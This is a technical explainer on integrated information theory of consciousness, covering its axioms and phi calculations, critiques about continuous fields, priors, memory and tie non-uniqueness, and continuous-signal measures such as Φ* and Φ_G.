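# Integrated information theory applied to physical fields and quantum systems instead of logic gates

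## What integrated information theory measures and why it needs discrete units

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004. Its central claim is that consciousness is identical to a kind of information that a physical system has about itself, and it gives formulas for the amount and character of that information. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the integration has to be physical and not merely functional. The system's parts must act on one another in a way that makes them one thing, and behaving as one thing is not enough. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets out the current version of the theory in full.

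Integrated information theory (IIT) in principle covers any physical system, such as a brain, a computer chip or a stone, but in practice its mathematics covers networks of a few parts, each with a few possible states, which all update together in steps. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014), which introduced IIT 3.0, gives neurons and logic gates as examples of such parts. A logic gate is an electronic component that converts on/off inputs into an on/off output by a fixed rule. Fundamental physics has no neurons or logic gates and describes the world with quantum states and with fields, which are quantities that have a value at every point of space and time. Whether the theory still works for fields and quantum states depends on what exactly it computes.

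### Six properties of experience

Tononi and his colleagues begin with experience and work back to matter. They hold that six properties are true of every conceivable experience, and they call these axioms:

- Existence: there is an experience.
- Intrinsicality: it exists for itself, whether or not anyone else observes it.
- Information: it is specific, this experience and not another.
- Integration: it is one whole and does not come apart into separate experiences.
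- Exclusion: it is definite, with this content, no less and no more.
- Composition: it has structure, made up of distinctions (a book, a patch of blue) and the relations that bind them.

In their critical review, *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) do not contest the list, but they say that exclusion, unlike the others, is not obvious from introspection. This matters because the theory later relies heavily on exclusion to determine where one conscious system ends and how large its parts are.

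Each axiom then becomes a requirement on the substrate, the set of physical units that has the experience. IIT makes this translation by defining physical existence as cause–effect power, the ability to "take and make a difference". Experience exists for itself, so the substrate must have causes and effects within itself. Experience is one whole, so those causes and effects must not reduce to those of separate parts. In IIT 4.0, a complete table of how the units respond to interventions contains everything there is to know about a substrate physically. Laws of nature and intrinsic properties have no further role, so voltage or mass can matter to consciousness only through the numbers in that table.

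### The calculation on two units

The smallest useful example has two binary units, A and B. At each step A takes the state that B just had, and B takes the state that A just had. Both are now on. Writing 1 for on and 0 for off, with A first, the table of transition probabilities is:

| Now | Next 00 | Next 01 | Next 10 | Next 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
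| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An investigator fills in such a table by putting the system into every possible state, including states it would never reach on its own, and recording what follows. The formalism also assumes that, given the present state, each unit's next state is independent of the others'. If the two units were part of a larger network, the calculation would treat the remaining units as background and remove their contribution.

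Next comes the maximum-entropy prior: before looking at the current state, treat all four states as equally likely. The reason lies in intrinsicality. How often an observer happens to see each state depends on the surroundings and on the period of observation, and neither belongs to the system itself. With this prior, the chance that both units are on at the next step is the average of the last column, 1/4. Given that both are on now, the probability is 1. IIT 4.0 measures the difference that the current state makes to a possible next state as

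ii = p(next | now) × log₂[ p(next | now) / p(next) ],

which here comes to 1 × log₂(1/0.25) = 2. Where several next states are possible, the one with the largest value counts as the system's effect. The same procedure runs backwards to find the cause. Only 11 leads to 11, so the current state picks out its predecessor with certainty, again with a value of 2.

The theory measures information in ibits, or intrinsic bits. A value in ibits is the information in bits for one particular state, multiplied by the probability of that state. A single unit whose next state is certain has 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 ibit. If a second unit that behaves like a coin flip is added, any joint next state has a probability of at most 0.5 against a chance level of 0.25, so the pair has 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5 ibits. In bits, the total would have stayed at 1. Adding noise therefore lowers the value for the whole system,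 which is how the theory penalises a system for including parts it does not control.

To test whether the two units form one system, the calculation cuts a connection between them by replacing its signal with noise. If the connection from B to A is cut, A receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, while B still copies A and is certain to be on. The probability that both are on at the next step falls from 1 to 0.5, a loss of 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 ibit on the effect side. The cause side also loses 1 ibit, because the state 11 would now follow from its own cause only half the time. When the two losses differ, the smaller one counts.

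Cutting the connection from A to B instead causes the same loss. Cutting both makes each unit's state a coin flip, which gives a probability of 0.25 and a loss of 2 ibits. The rule is to take the cut that matters least, because a system is no more unified than its weakest link. Comparing the losses directly would favour cuts that sever very little. In *System Integrated Information* (2023), Marshall, Grasso and colleagues therefore divide each loss by the largest loss that the same cut could cause in any system of that size, and they prove that this maximum equals the number of possible connections severed. For the two units the ratios are 1/1, 1/1 and 2/2, so every cut ties. IIT 4.0 breaks such ties by choosing the cut with the largest undivided loss, so the integrated information of the system, φ_s or "small phi", is 2 ibits. It is a little uncomfortable that the simplest example depends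 on a tie-break, and Albantakis and colleagues list the treatment of ties among the choices still open to revision.

Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026) later argued in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* that a system must also provide itself with alternatives. Their example is a lone unit that copies its own state. An experimenter can set it to 0 and then to 1 and see that it copies, but a unit that is on and left to itself has no alternative to staying on. They call the missing property intrinsic differentiation, measure it as −log₂ of the probability of the specified state, and cap φ_s at that value. In the two-unit network the next state is certain, so intrinsic differentiation is −log₂(1) = 0 and φ_s drops from 2 ibits to zero. If the units are somewhat unreliable, φ_s is positive again. For example, if each unit copies the other with probability 0.9, the joint next state 11 has probability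 0.81, and φ_s is about 1.37 ibits under the 2023 formula and about 0.30 under the revised one. With pure noise both formulas give zero. The 1-ibit loss from the single cut is the same under both, but whether a perfectly reliable mechanism can be conscious depends on which formula is used.

### Why one-way networks score zero

Without the wire from B to A, A still drives B but nothing in the network drives A. The calculation must still consider a cut from B to A, but no connection remains there to cut. Noise there changes no probability, so the loss is log₂(1) = 0, and because the least damaging cut determines the result, φ_s is zero. Every purely feed-forward network, in which signals never return, contains a cut of this kind. The theory's cuts also have a direction for this reason, since something that can only send to the rest of the system, or only receive from it, is not part of the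 whole from the system's own point of view.

Networks that behave identically can differ in integrated information. Albantakis and colleagues compare three networks of three binary units, each of which counts eight coins and then opens a toll gate. The networks give identical outputs and run through equivalent cycles of eight internal states. Two of them have a φ_s of 2 ibits under the 2023 formula. In the third, one unit feeds the other two and receives nothing back, so φ_s is zero and the network splits into three smaller systems. Because a feed-forward network can reproduce the input–output behaviour of any discrete network with loops, Albantakis and colleagues conclude that highly intelligent software on feed-forward hardware would experience nothing, or nearly nothing, however human its behaviour. Critics may find this hard to believe, but it follows directly from the axioms as Tononi's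 group translates them. Applying the theory correctly therefore requires an accurate physical description of the hardware.

### Overlapping systems, and the second phi

The same neuron belongs to a pair, a cluster and a whole brain, and many of these overlapping sets will have a positive φ_s. Under the exclusion postulate, only the set with the highest φ_s is conscious, and every set that overlaps it is ruled out. In one three-unit network from the 2023 paper, a pair of units has a φ_s of 0.17 ibits, one of its members alone has 0.04, and all three together have 0.13, so the pair is what the theory calls a complex. Repeating the search among the remaining units divides the whole network into complexes that do not overlap.

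φ_s settles which system is conscious. A different number, Φ or "big phi", stands for how much consciousness it has. To obtain it one takes every subset of units inside the complex (a mechanism) and finds the subset whose past or future state it constrains most irreducibly (its purview). Each mechanism with an irreducible cause and effect that agree with those of the whole complex contributes a "distinction", and distinctions whose purviews overlap in the same state form "relations". Φ is the sum of the integrated information of all of these, and the full structure is supposed to be the experience itself, with its particular quality.

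The two quantities can differ greatly. A ring of six slightly noisy copying units has a φ_s of 1.74 ibits and a Φ of only 7.65, because single units are the only mechanisms in it that contribute. A densely interlinked lattice, also of six units, reaches a Φ of 11,452 ibits. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, proved that Φ has no upper limit, using a family of rings whose units compute a simple logical function of themselves and two neighbours. Φ passes 10⁴⁶ at forty units, and each ring has a higher φ_s than any of its subsystems. However, the units in these rings are deterministic, so the 2026 cap on φ_s would disqualify them all.

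"Φ" has a different meaning in older work. An appendix to the 2022 preprint of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* explains that version 3.0 worked out a system's internal structure before judging its integration, whereas version 4.0 first identifies the complex, using φ_s alone. In 3.0, the big Φ covered only the distinctions affected by the least damaging cut and did not include relations. Version 3.0 also compared probability distributions by the earth mover's distance, roughly the work needed to reshape one heap of probability into another, while version 4.0 uses the product of probability and logarithm given above. Any translation of IIT into physics is therefore based on one particular version of the theory.

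### Choosing the grain

The units in the examples are given in advance, but those of a physical system have to be chosen. One can describe a brain in terms of regions, cells, molecules or quarks, and follow it by the minute or by the microsecond. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three choices, which together make up the grain: how to divide space into components, how long a time step to use, and which conditions of a component to count as its states (a neuron firing or silent, say, or the number of spikes in a population). Different grains give different tables, and so generally different values of φ_s.

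The right grain is again the one that maximises the system's φ_s. A coarser "macro" unit is a group of finer units, together with a rule that turns their joint condition into a single state. For example, a cluster of a hundred neurons might count as on whenever more than half of them fire. A group qualifies as a unit only if it is itself integrated, and more so than any system one could build from its parts. Without that condition, an analyst could produce integration by grouping loosely related parts. φ_s can be higher at a macro grain because grouping may average out noise. Under the revised formula, it can also be higher because many microscopic arrangements realise the same macro state, which gives a macro unit alternatives even where the microscopic dynamics are nearly deterministic. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) treats macro units as the typical case for a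 complex.

It is a neat rule, and an expensive one. To apply it literally, one needs the table, all the cuts and all the competing subsets at every grain there is. Albantakis and colleagues concede that a complete analysis is feasible only for idealised systems of a few units, and Barrett and colleagues add that nobody has investigated how one would search the space of grains for a real object. (Whether the calculation even has an answer at every grain is a further dispute.)

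### Observer-independence and the physics of fields

An engineer modeling a circuit can pick whatever level of detail suits the job, but in IIT the grain can't be chosen for convenience. If an experience is identical to a structure in the physical system, then that structure must exist regardless of who describes it. Albantakis and colleagues say that its quality and quantity must be "observer-independent and cannot be arbitrary". Phi must therefore be as objective as mass or electric charge, and the way an analyst divides a piece of matter should not change what mind the theory attributes to it.

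Almost every step in calculating phi requires discreteness. The table has one row per state, so the number of states must be finite. "Equally likely" means a probability of one divided by that number. "Now" and "next" presuppose a time step, and a cut presupposes separate, connected parts. Tononi's group defends this starting point as a form of atomism. Ideally, one begins from the smallest units that anyone can observe and manipulate, so that nothing gets left out. But as Barrett and colleagues point out, the most successful theories in physics, including general relativity, Maxwell's electromagnetism and the standard model of particle physics, describe continuous fields that evolve in continuous time. Space and time may turn out to be discrete at the Planck scale, far below anything observable, but IIT does not derive its units from any such theory. Quantum mechanics adds another difficulty,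 since a quantum system need not be in one definite state from a list. At the end of their paper, Albantakis and colleagues ask whether a finite set of atomic units is compatible with current physics, and leave the question open.

None of this refutes the theory, since a continuous quantity can always be divided into a grid, as physicists do when they simulate a field on a computer. But the grid is part of the simulation rather than the field. For phi to be a property of the field, either its value must stop depending on the grid as the grid gets finer, or something in the physics must determine which grid is correct.

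A transistor is an electrically controlled switch from which engineers build logic gates. In a circuit diagram it is either on or off, and a table like the one above captures its role completely. The physical transistor is a region of silicon in which voltages vary continuously, very large numbers of electrons move, and an electromagnetic field extends through the device and past its edges. Albantakis and colleagues insist that phi describes something real only when the units can be physically observed and manipulated. A transistor seems to meet this requirement, but "on" and "off" are names that a designer gave to two ranges of voltage. An analysis that starts from those names may assess only the designer's description, rather than the piece of matter that the theory is about.

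## Barrett and Mediano's three reasons why phi is undefined for many physical systems

Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, argue that big Φ, as defined in IIT 3.0, has no value for many physical systems, including many whose states vary smoothly. They set aside the common complaint that Φ takes far too long to compute, allowing that a physical system might somehow embody the maximum over all its grains even if no computer could find it. If Φ is a basic physical quantity, they say, only one formula should be consistent with the axioms, and that formula should give a result for every physical system.

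Barrett and Mediano argue that phi is undefined for many physical systems for three reasons. First, the theory does not specify the distance between two states. Second, it requires a uniform prior, which unbounded quantities cannot have. Third, it requires transition probabilities, which systems with memory lack. The new formulas in IIT 4.0 resolve much of the first problem but leave most of the other two unresolved.

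### The distance between two states

The earth mover's distance used in IIT 3.0 depends on how far probability moves between states, so it requires a distance between any two states of the system. For binary units, IIT 3.0 counts the units that differ, so 00 and 11 are two steps apart. For units with more than two levels, several distances are reasonable. Suppose two units each have levels from 0 to 5, and we measure how far (3,4) and (5,0) are from (0,0). Adding the differences gives 7 and 5, the straight-line distance is 5 for both, and taking only the largest difference gives 4 and 5. Depending on the distance chosen, (3,4) is therefore farther from (0,0) than (5,0) is, equally far, or nearer. Barrett and Mediano find no principle in the theory that selects one of these distances.

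The choice can even determine whether phi stays finite. Suppose a unit has n levels, numbered from 0 to n − 1. The earth mover's distance between certainty that the unit is at level 0 and a uniform distribution over all levels is (n − 1)/2, which grows from 0.5 for 2 levels to 511.5 for 1,024. Dividing each distance by the full range, n − 1, gives 0.5 for any n.

The product of probability and logarithm that replaced the earth mover's distance in IIT 4.0 comes from Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues (2020), in *A measure for intrinsic information*. For two distributions P and Q, their "intrinsic difference" is

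D(P,Q) = max over i of pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where i runs over the states. Only probabilities enter this formula. Renumbering or reordering the states changes nothing, so the theory no longer needs a distance between them. That part of the objection is gone, although at some cost. A voltage that ends up a hair away from the expected level now counts as a miss in the same way as one that ends up at the far end of the range.

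Barbosa and colleagues prove that this measure of difference is the only one that satisfies three requirements. They consider someone who receives a single symbol and has no access to the channel that carried it. The symbol must arrive with a probability above chance, the information must belong to that individual symbol, and the receiver must not separate signal from noise.

The requirements allow only one measure, but it is less clear whether the axioms of IIT dictate those requirements. Albantakis and colleagues say that the requirements "align with the postulates", which is weaker than saying they follow from them. They also acknowledge that their measure of a system's causes is not strictly an intrinsic difference, because its first factor comes from Bayes' rule. In 2026 Mayner and colleagues kept the 2023 quantity as only one component of intrinsic information and added differentiation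 as a second, so the theory's measure changed even though the uniqueness theorem still held. This gives some support to Barrett and Mediano's suspicion that the axioms are compatible with more than one formula.

The theorem also concerns discrete states. *Mechanism Integrated Information*, a 2021 paper from the same group, states the required properties for discrete distributions p₁ to pₙ. With a continuous voltage, each exact value has probability zero, so one would have to use a probability density, such as 0.02 per millivolt. The units cancel inside the logarithm but remain in the factor in front of it. Since 0.02 per millivolt equals 20 per volt, switching from millivolts to volts would multiply the result by a thousand.

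### A prior for quantities without limits

The theory's uniform prior works for a voltage between two fixed limits, because the probability can be spread evenly between them. It doesn't work over an infinite range, where a constant density adds up to either infinity or zero, never to 1. Barrett and Mediano give the example of a neuron's membrane potential, the voltage across its membrane. It stays within a modest range in practice, but nobody can state precise absolute limits for it. The same problem arises for any variable with a bell-shaped or exponential distribution.

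An investigator could choose wide limits, but the amount of information would then depend on how wide they were. Suppose a neuron's next voltage is certain to fall within a particular band 10 millivolts wide. If the limits are 160 millivolts apart, that band is one of 16, and the current state specifies log₂ 16 = 4 ibits. If they are 320 millivolts apart, it specifies 5 ibits. Each doubling of the range adds another ibit, even though the neuron has not changed.

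Even if a variable has real limits, spreading probability evenly between them gives different results on different scales. If a particle can have any speed up to some maximum and all speeds are equally likely, the probability that it moves at less than half the maximum speed is 1/2. Its kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so half the maximum speed corresponds to a quarter of the maximum energy. If all energies are equally likely instead, the probability is 1/4. Barrett and Mediano therefore say that dividing a continuous variable into states first requires a canonical way of doing so.

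Barrett and Mediano object to using the frequencies with which the system actually visits its states, because those statistics could change the moment the recording stops. An observer would never know whether the record covered everything the system could do. Tononi's group also rejects observed frequencies, so IIT 4.0 keeps the uniform prior, and Albantakis and colleagues simply assume that the number of states is finite. On that assumption, the theory can be applied to the voltage only if the voltage has a finite number of levels.

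### How information grows with finer levels

Under integrated information theory, a variable should be divided into the number of levels that gives the highest integrated information. If a variable has n levels and its next value is a perfect copy of its present one, the probability of the right level is 1, against 1/n by chance. Under the 2023 formula, the present state then specifies 1 × log₂ n ibits, which is 1 for 2 levels, 10 for 1,024 and 20 for about a million. A finer division always gives a higher value, so the maximum that is supposed to define the system does not exist.

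Noise can stop this growth. Suppose the copy always lands in the correct sixteenth of the range, but at a random place within it. The table below compares this noisy copy with a perfect one. For the perfect copy, bits and ibits are the same because the next level is certain.

| Levels | Perfect copy (bits or ibits) | Noisy copy (bits) | Noisy copy (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
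| 32 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 64 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 4 | 0.06 |

Measured in bits, the value for the noisy copy stops rising at 16 levels. Measured in ibits, it falls beyond 16 levels, because the formula multiplies by the probability of one particular level, and that probability shrinks as the levels get finer. So the 2023 formula does have a best grain in this example, and the noise determines it. This is better for IIT than the objection suggests, but the example has a bounded range and an agreed scale. It also needs noise that is part of the physics, and Maxwell's equations for the electromagnetic field contain none.

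The 2026 revision by Mayner and colleagues limits phi to the alternatives that a system provides for itself, so a perfect copy scores zero however many levels it has. The noisy copy also scores zero at 16 levels, where the next level is certain, but scores higher at 32. The grain that gives the highest phi therefore depends on the version of the formula. Barrett and Mediano had asked for a proof that phi has an upper bound over all finite divisions. In 2026, Barrett and colleagues still describe it as uncertain whether the theory's quantities stay bounded as the number of states increases.

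A maximum over infinitely many grains can exist, and Barrett and Mediano cite a precedent from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is the rate at which a system produces new information, measured at whichever grain gives the highest rate. For example, suppose a rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. In binary, each step moves the digits one place to the left and reveals one previously hidden digit, so the rate is 1 bit per step, and finer divisions do not raise it. The entropy stays finite because it counts only what is new at each step, whereas intrinsic information counts everything that the present state specifies about the next one. Barrett and Mediano suggest that IIT might borrow from Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, but they do not work out how, and the entropy is well-defined only for ergodic systems, whose long-run statistics do not depend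 on where they start.

### A random walk with a threshold

Even with finite states and a fixed scale, the calculation needs the probability of each next state given the present one. A system has such probabilities only if it is Markovian, meaning that earlier states have no further influence on the next one. Barrett and Mediano illustrate the problem with a walker on the whole numbers who moves up or down by one at each step, with equal probability. The walker's position is Markovian. But a unit that is on when the walker is above some threshold and off otherwise describes the position more coarsely, and its state is not Markovian.

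What is the probability that the unit, being on now, is still on at the next step? Only a walker on the first integer above the threshold can leave the upper region, and from there it leaves half the time. The answer thus depends on how likely the walker is to be on that integer. Suppose it is equally likely to be on any of the first N integers above the threshold. Then it is on the lowest one with probability 1/N, and the chance of staying above is

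1 − 1/(2N).

For N = 1 this is 0.5, for N = 10 it is 0.95 and for N = 1,000 it is 0.9995. The walker can reach infinitely many integers, so the walk provides no basis for choosing one value of N over another.

A walker of this kind is certain to cross the threshold again and again. Letting N go to infinity contradicts this, because it gives a probability of 1, which describes a unit that never switches off.

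When the unit is on, no single number gives its chance of staying on, because that chance depends on how long it has been on. If the unit has only just switched on, the walker must be on the first integer above the threshold, and the chance of staying on is 1/2. If the unit is still on one step later, the walker must be on the second integer, too far from the threshold to cross it in one move, so the chance is 1. After another step, the walker is on the first or third integer with equal probability, and the chance is 3/4.

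Barrett and Mediano consider a repair that assigns a uniform distribution to the whole past and checks whether the result converges as the history gets longer. It may converge for some systems, but it does not for a random walk, because the range of possible positions keeps growing with the length of the history. They also cite evidence that real systems have memory, including brain activity at scales from the electrical signals on the scalp (EEG) down to the currents through single ion channels in a cell's membrane.

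### Whether a defender could exclude some grains

The walker's position may be well behaved at one grain while the threshold unit has memory at another. Memory at one grain is enough for Barrett and Mediano's conclusion, because phi is the maximum over all grains, and that maximum cannot be determined when the value at one grain is missing.

One can still identify the largest phi despite an undefined value at one grain, if that value has a low enough upper bound. A single on/off unit never specifies more than 1 ibit about itself, so its missing value can't be the largest if the system has 5 ibits at another grain. But the upper bound rises with the number of units, and it is very high for a brain described as millions of neurons. If neurons have memory at that grain, the missing value could well be the largest.

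A defender might instead count only Markovian grains. The maximum would then be meaningful wherever at least one such grain exists and the values at those grains have an upper bound. However, the rule needs a justification, and none of the six axioms concerns memory. It would also have to be exact, since any tolerance ("nearly Markovian") requires someone to choose a cut-off. And it could exclude the grains at which IIT's proponents expect to find consciousness, including those that neuroscientists normally use to describe brains.

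Albantakis and colleagues already require a macro unit to be more integrated than anything built from its parts. The difficulty remains because checking this requires calculating φ_s for the unit and for those alternatives, which takes the same kind of transition probabilities.

Another standard way to make a system Markovian is to include its past in its present state. If a unit's behaviour depends on its last two states, one can treat the pair as a single state with four possible values. With the threshold unit, no fixed number of past steps is enough, because the walker may have been above the threshold for any length of time. The number of states becomes infinite, and the uniform prior fails again. Albantakis and colleagues also require that an investigator be able to manipulate the substrate, and it is hard to see how a past state could be part of a substrate that exists now.

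A more promising reply uses their assumption of a complete description at the finest level. If the walker were confined to a closed corridor with exactly N places above the threshold, an experimenter could set it on each place in turn, record whether the unit stays on, and average the results. The probability 1 − 1/(2N) would then be a fact about the corridor, even though the unit's longer record would still have memory. If nature has a finite bottom level with Markovian dynamics, this removes much of the third problem. If it does not, N is arbitrary or infinite, as in the original example. IIT assumes such a level without deriving it.

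### Whole trajectories in place of single steps

*The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* (Kleiner and Tull, 2020) generalizes the theory, with IIT 3.0 as a special case. According to Barrett and colleagues, Kleiner and Tull suggested that the problem of memory might go away if the calculation used a system's entire future trajectories, not just its next state. This is reasonable, since a trajectory shows delayed effects that a single step misses.

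Barrett and colleagues replied in 2026 that the gap is in how the algorithm handles dynamics with memory. One step calculates how part of a system evolves when the present state of another part is unknown, by assigning a distribution to that unknown state. If the dynamics have memory, the evolution also depends on past states, so this distribution is not enough to specify it.

For example, unit A might switch on only if unit B is on now and was also on one step ago. To ignore B, the calculation replaces its present state with a coin flip. The probability that A switches on is then half the probability that B was on one step ago, which is unspecified and can be anything from 0 to 1. Listing A's states for the next hundred steps does not help, because the first state already depends on that probability. Tossing a coin for B's earlier state as well gives 1/4, but this is the repair by uniform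 histories again, which has no stable result for systems like the random walk.

Barrett and Mediano suspect that the only solution may be to define phi from the geometry of a system's state at a single instant, rather than from its past and future states. Barrett had earlier proposed this idea for fields.

### Ties that give one circuit 83 values

These problems concern systems outside the theory's usual range, but Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, found a separate fault in IIT 3.0 that affects even the small circuits it was designed for. Their example is an AND gate and an OR gate, both off, each of which receives the states of both gates as input. They found 83 different values of Φ for this circuit, all consistent with the published definition. Only one of these values is zero, so the theory doesn't determine whether the circuit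 is conscious.

Φ takes different values because of ties in the calculation. For each mechanism, IIT 3.0 selects the purview that the mechanism constrains most irreducibly. When the AND gate is the mechanism, three candidates for its past purview (the AND gate, the OR gate and the pair) all have a small phi of 1/6. The choice between them affects Φ because the algorithm also uses the probability distribution over the chosen purview, and these distributions differ. In a simplified calculation with this mechanism alone, Hanson and Walker obtain Φ = 5/36 when they choose the pair as both past and future purview, and 5/72 when they choose the AND gate for both. The full calculation has many such choices, and their combinations produce the 83 values.

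PyPhi, the standard software for computing Φ, reports one value, 0.0903. It selects the largest of the tied purviews and, if several are equally large, uses the first one it finds. Hanson and Walker wrote a version that follows every branch and applied it to ten small systems from the literature. Only the pair of units that copy each other had a unique value. For three of the ten, Φ could be either zero or positive. One of these, a three-node part of a model of the fission yeast cell cycle, had 244 possible values from 0 to 0.83. The original study had published 0.09.

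Earlier authors had proposed different rules for ties, and Hanson and Walker show that none is satisfactory. Choosing the largest or smallest purview fails when the tied purviews are the same size, as happens with three majority gates that all feed one another. Rejecting all tied purviews gives a definite answer, but it is zero for the AND and OR circuit, even though the circuit's gates plainly combine information from both inputs.

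Hanson and Walker also argue, less convincingly, that ties must become more common in larger systems. They compare the number of possible small-phi values with n! candidate purviews, where n is the number of states. But a system of m binary units has 2ᵐ states and only 2ᵐ − 1 non-empty subsets that could serve as purviews, which is too few for counting alone to force a tie. The examples show that ties occur in small symmetrical circuits, but how often they occur in something like a brain is unknown.

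IIT 4.0 removes the source of the 83 values. It uses φ_s alone to identify the complex, so a tie between purviews can no longer change whether a system is conscious. The choice of purview can still affect which distinctions overlap, and therefore which relations count towards Φ, so IIT 4.0 resolves these ties by choosing the purview that gives the system the larger Φ. It resolves ties between possible causes or effects of a whole system by choosing the one with the larger integrated information.

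Albantakis and colleagues justify these rules with a "principle of maximal existence", which holds that "what exists is what exists the most". The principle is not among the six axioms. Hanson and Walker had said the theory would need an additional postulate to choose between tied values, and IIT 4.0 has in effect added one.

The rule for tied systems is odder. If overlapping systems tie for the highest φ_s, all of them are excluded and the next best unique system becomes the complex. For example, if three units A, B and C sit in a row and the pairs AB and BC tie for the highest φ_s, neither pair is conscious, because both contain B. If C becomes slightly noisier, so that the φ_s of BC falls just below that of AB, then AB becomes a complex. Exact ties may be rare in irregular matter, but in a perfectly uniform material, any candidate region overlaps with slightly shifted copies of itself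 that have the same φ_s.

### No phi for any real physical system

The yeast example's phi of 0.09 was calculated from a diagram in which each node is on or off and all nodes update together, not measured in a living cell. Barrett and colleagues state in 2026 that nobody has computed the IIT algorithm for any real physical system, or even for a realistic model of one. It has run only on systems with a finite number of binary units and no memory, and the calculation treats those units as if they had no smaller parts. In their view, the search for the best grain cannot begin until someone decides how to handle grains that have memory. Researchers who study brain recordings therefore use other measures. Most of these replace the uniform prior with the statistics of the recorded signals, which avoids these problems but yields a different quantity from phi.

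## Measures of integrated information for continuous signals

*Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* (Barrett and Seth, 2011) introduced the approach that most of these measures share. This approach replaces the uniform prior with the actual probability of each past state, which one can estimate from a recording even if the signal has no fixed limits. It also works for systems with memory, because the calculation needs only the joint statistics at two moments, and these exist whether or not earlier states still influence the system.

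The measure is built from mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a system X divided into parts A and B, it is

φ = I(X past; X now) − I(A past; A now) − I(B past; B now).

The "whole minus sum" measure takes the information that the present state of the whole system carries about its past state and subtracts the same quantity for each of its two parts taken alone. The researcher chooses the time lag between past and present. The measure averages over all the states in a recording, so a stretch of signal with steady statistics gets a single value, whereas phi in IIT is defined for one state at one moment.

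If the signals follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, their variances and covariances are all one needs:

I(X past; X now) = ½ ln[ det Σ(X) / det Σ(X | past) ].

Here Σ(X) is the table of variances and covariances, Σ(X | past) is the part of it that the past leaves unexplained, and the determinant (det) reduces each table to one number for the overall spread. For a single variable, the formula is half the logarithm of the ratio of its variance to the variance that the past leaves unexplained. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

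For non-Gaussian signals, Barrett and Seth suggest using the same calculation and interpreting the result as how much better a linear regression predicts when it uses the whole system rather than the parts separately. In their nine test networks, exponentially distributed noise gave about the same values as Gaussian noise.

### Two variables with a shared future

In an example with two variables, x and y, the next value of each is 0.4 times their current sum, plus its own independent noise with variance 1.

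The sum x + y is multiplied by 0.8 at each step and receives noise of variance 2, so its variance V settles at 5.56, the solution of V = 0.64V + 2. Each variable then has a variance of 0.16 × 5.56 + 1 = 1.89, and the covariance between them is 0.89. The covariance matrix of the whole system has determinant 1.89² − 0.89² = 2.78. Once the past is known, the only remaining uncertainty comes from the noise, whose covariance matrix has determinant 1. The whole system therefore carries ½ ln 2.78 = 0.511 nats of information about its past.

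For x alone, the covariance between its present and next values is 0.4 × (1.89 + 0.89) = 1.11. Dividing by the variance gives a correlation of 0.588. The past of x thus leaves a share of 1 − 0.588² = 0.654 of its variance unexplained, and x carries ½ ln(1/0.654) = 0.212 nats about its own past. The same holds for y. The measure is

0.511 − 0.212 − 0.212 = 0.086 nats (from unrounded values), or 0.124 bits.

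Now let the two noises have a correlation of 0.9, as if most of the noise came from a common source. The connections stay the same, and so does the information in the whole, because the spread of the signals and the spread of the noise shrink by the same factor. But x and y become near copies. The past of x alone now predicts their shared future almost as well as the past of both, so each part carries 0.479 nats, and the measure falls to 0.511 − 0.958 = −0.447 nats.

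*Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective* (Oizumi, Amari and colleagues, 2015) sets two limits for any quantity of this kind. It must not be negative, because the parts cannot generate more information than the whole that contains them, and it must not exceed the information in the whole. A negative value breaks the first limit and is hard to interpret as an amount of integration, let alone of consciousness. Values close to zero are arguably worse, because they are easy to miss as errors. At a noise correlation of about 0.15, the measure passes through zero, the value for two disconnected variables, although x and y still drive each other exactly as before.

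### Where to cut a larger network

Two variables can be split in only one way. With more variables, Barrett and Seth compare all splits into two parts to find the one where the parts are least integrated. Choosing the smallest raw loss would favour splitting off a single variable, so they divide each loss by the entropy (the uncertainty) of the less uncertain part and choose the split with the smallest ratio. They then report the raw loss for that split.

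This makes the result unstable. In one of Barrett and Seth's eight-variable networks, an even and an uneven division had nearly equal ratios, 0.0213 and 0.0218, but the losses themselves were 0.127 and 0.097 nats. In ten simulated recordings of 10,000 time points each, only four gave a value near the correct 0.127. In another network, gradually weakening one connection made the measure jump. Barrett and Seth conclude that such a quantity is hard to accept as a fundamental physical property. The entropy of a continuous variable also changes with its unit, so switching from volts to millivolts could change which division counts as the weakest.

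### Three ways to remove the negative values

Stochastic interaction, an obvious alternative to whole minus sum, measures how much *uncertainty* about the past increases when the system is divided. It never falls below zero, but it can exceed the upper limit. If x and y have no connections at all, not even to themselves, their past carries no information about their present. With a noise correlation of 0.9, stochastic interaction is still 0.83 nats, all of it due to the correlation between the two noises at the same instant.

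Oizumi and colleagues propose a measure, Φ*, based on decoding. Suppose someone infers the past state of a system from its present state. With the correct statistics, they can extract all the information in the whole. With a false model in which each part evolves independently, they extract less, and Φ* is the difference. Φ* meets both limits. When the parts are perfect copies, ignoring one of them loses no information, so Φ* is zero instead of negative.

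*A unified framework for information integration based on information geometry* (Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari, 2015) defines the geometric measure, Φ_G, as the distance between the true probability distribution and the closest distribution in which the present of each part depends only on that part's own past. This constraint removes only the influences between parts across time. The parts may still be correlated at the same moment, so shared noise no longer counts as integration. In the Gaussian case, Φ_G compares the prediction errors of the best disconnected model with those of the full model.

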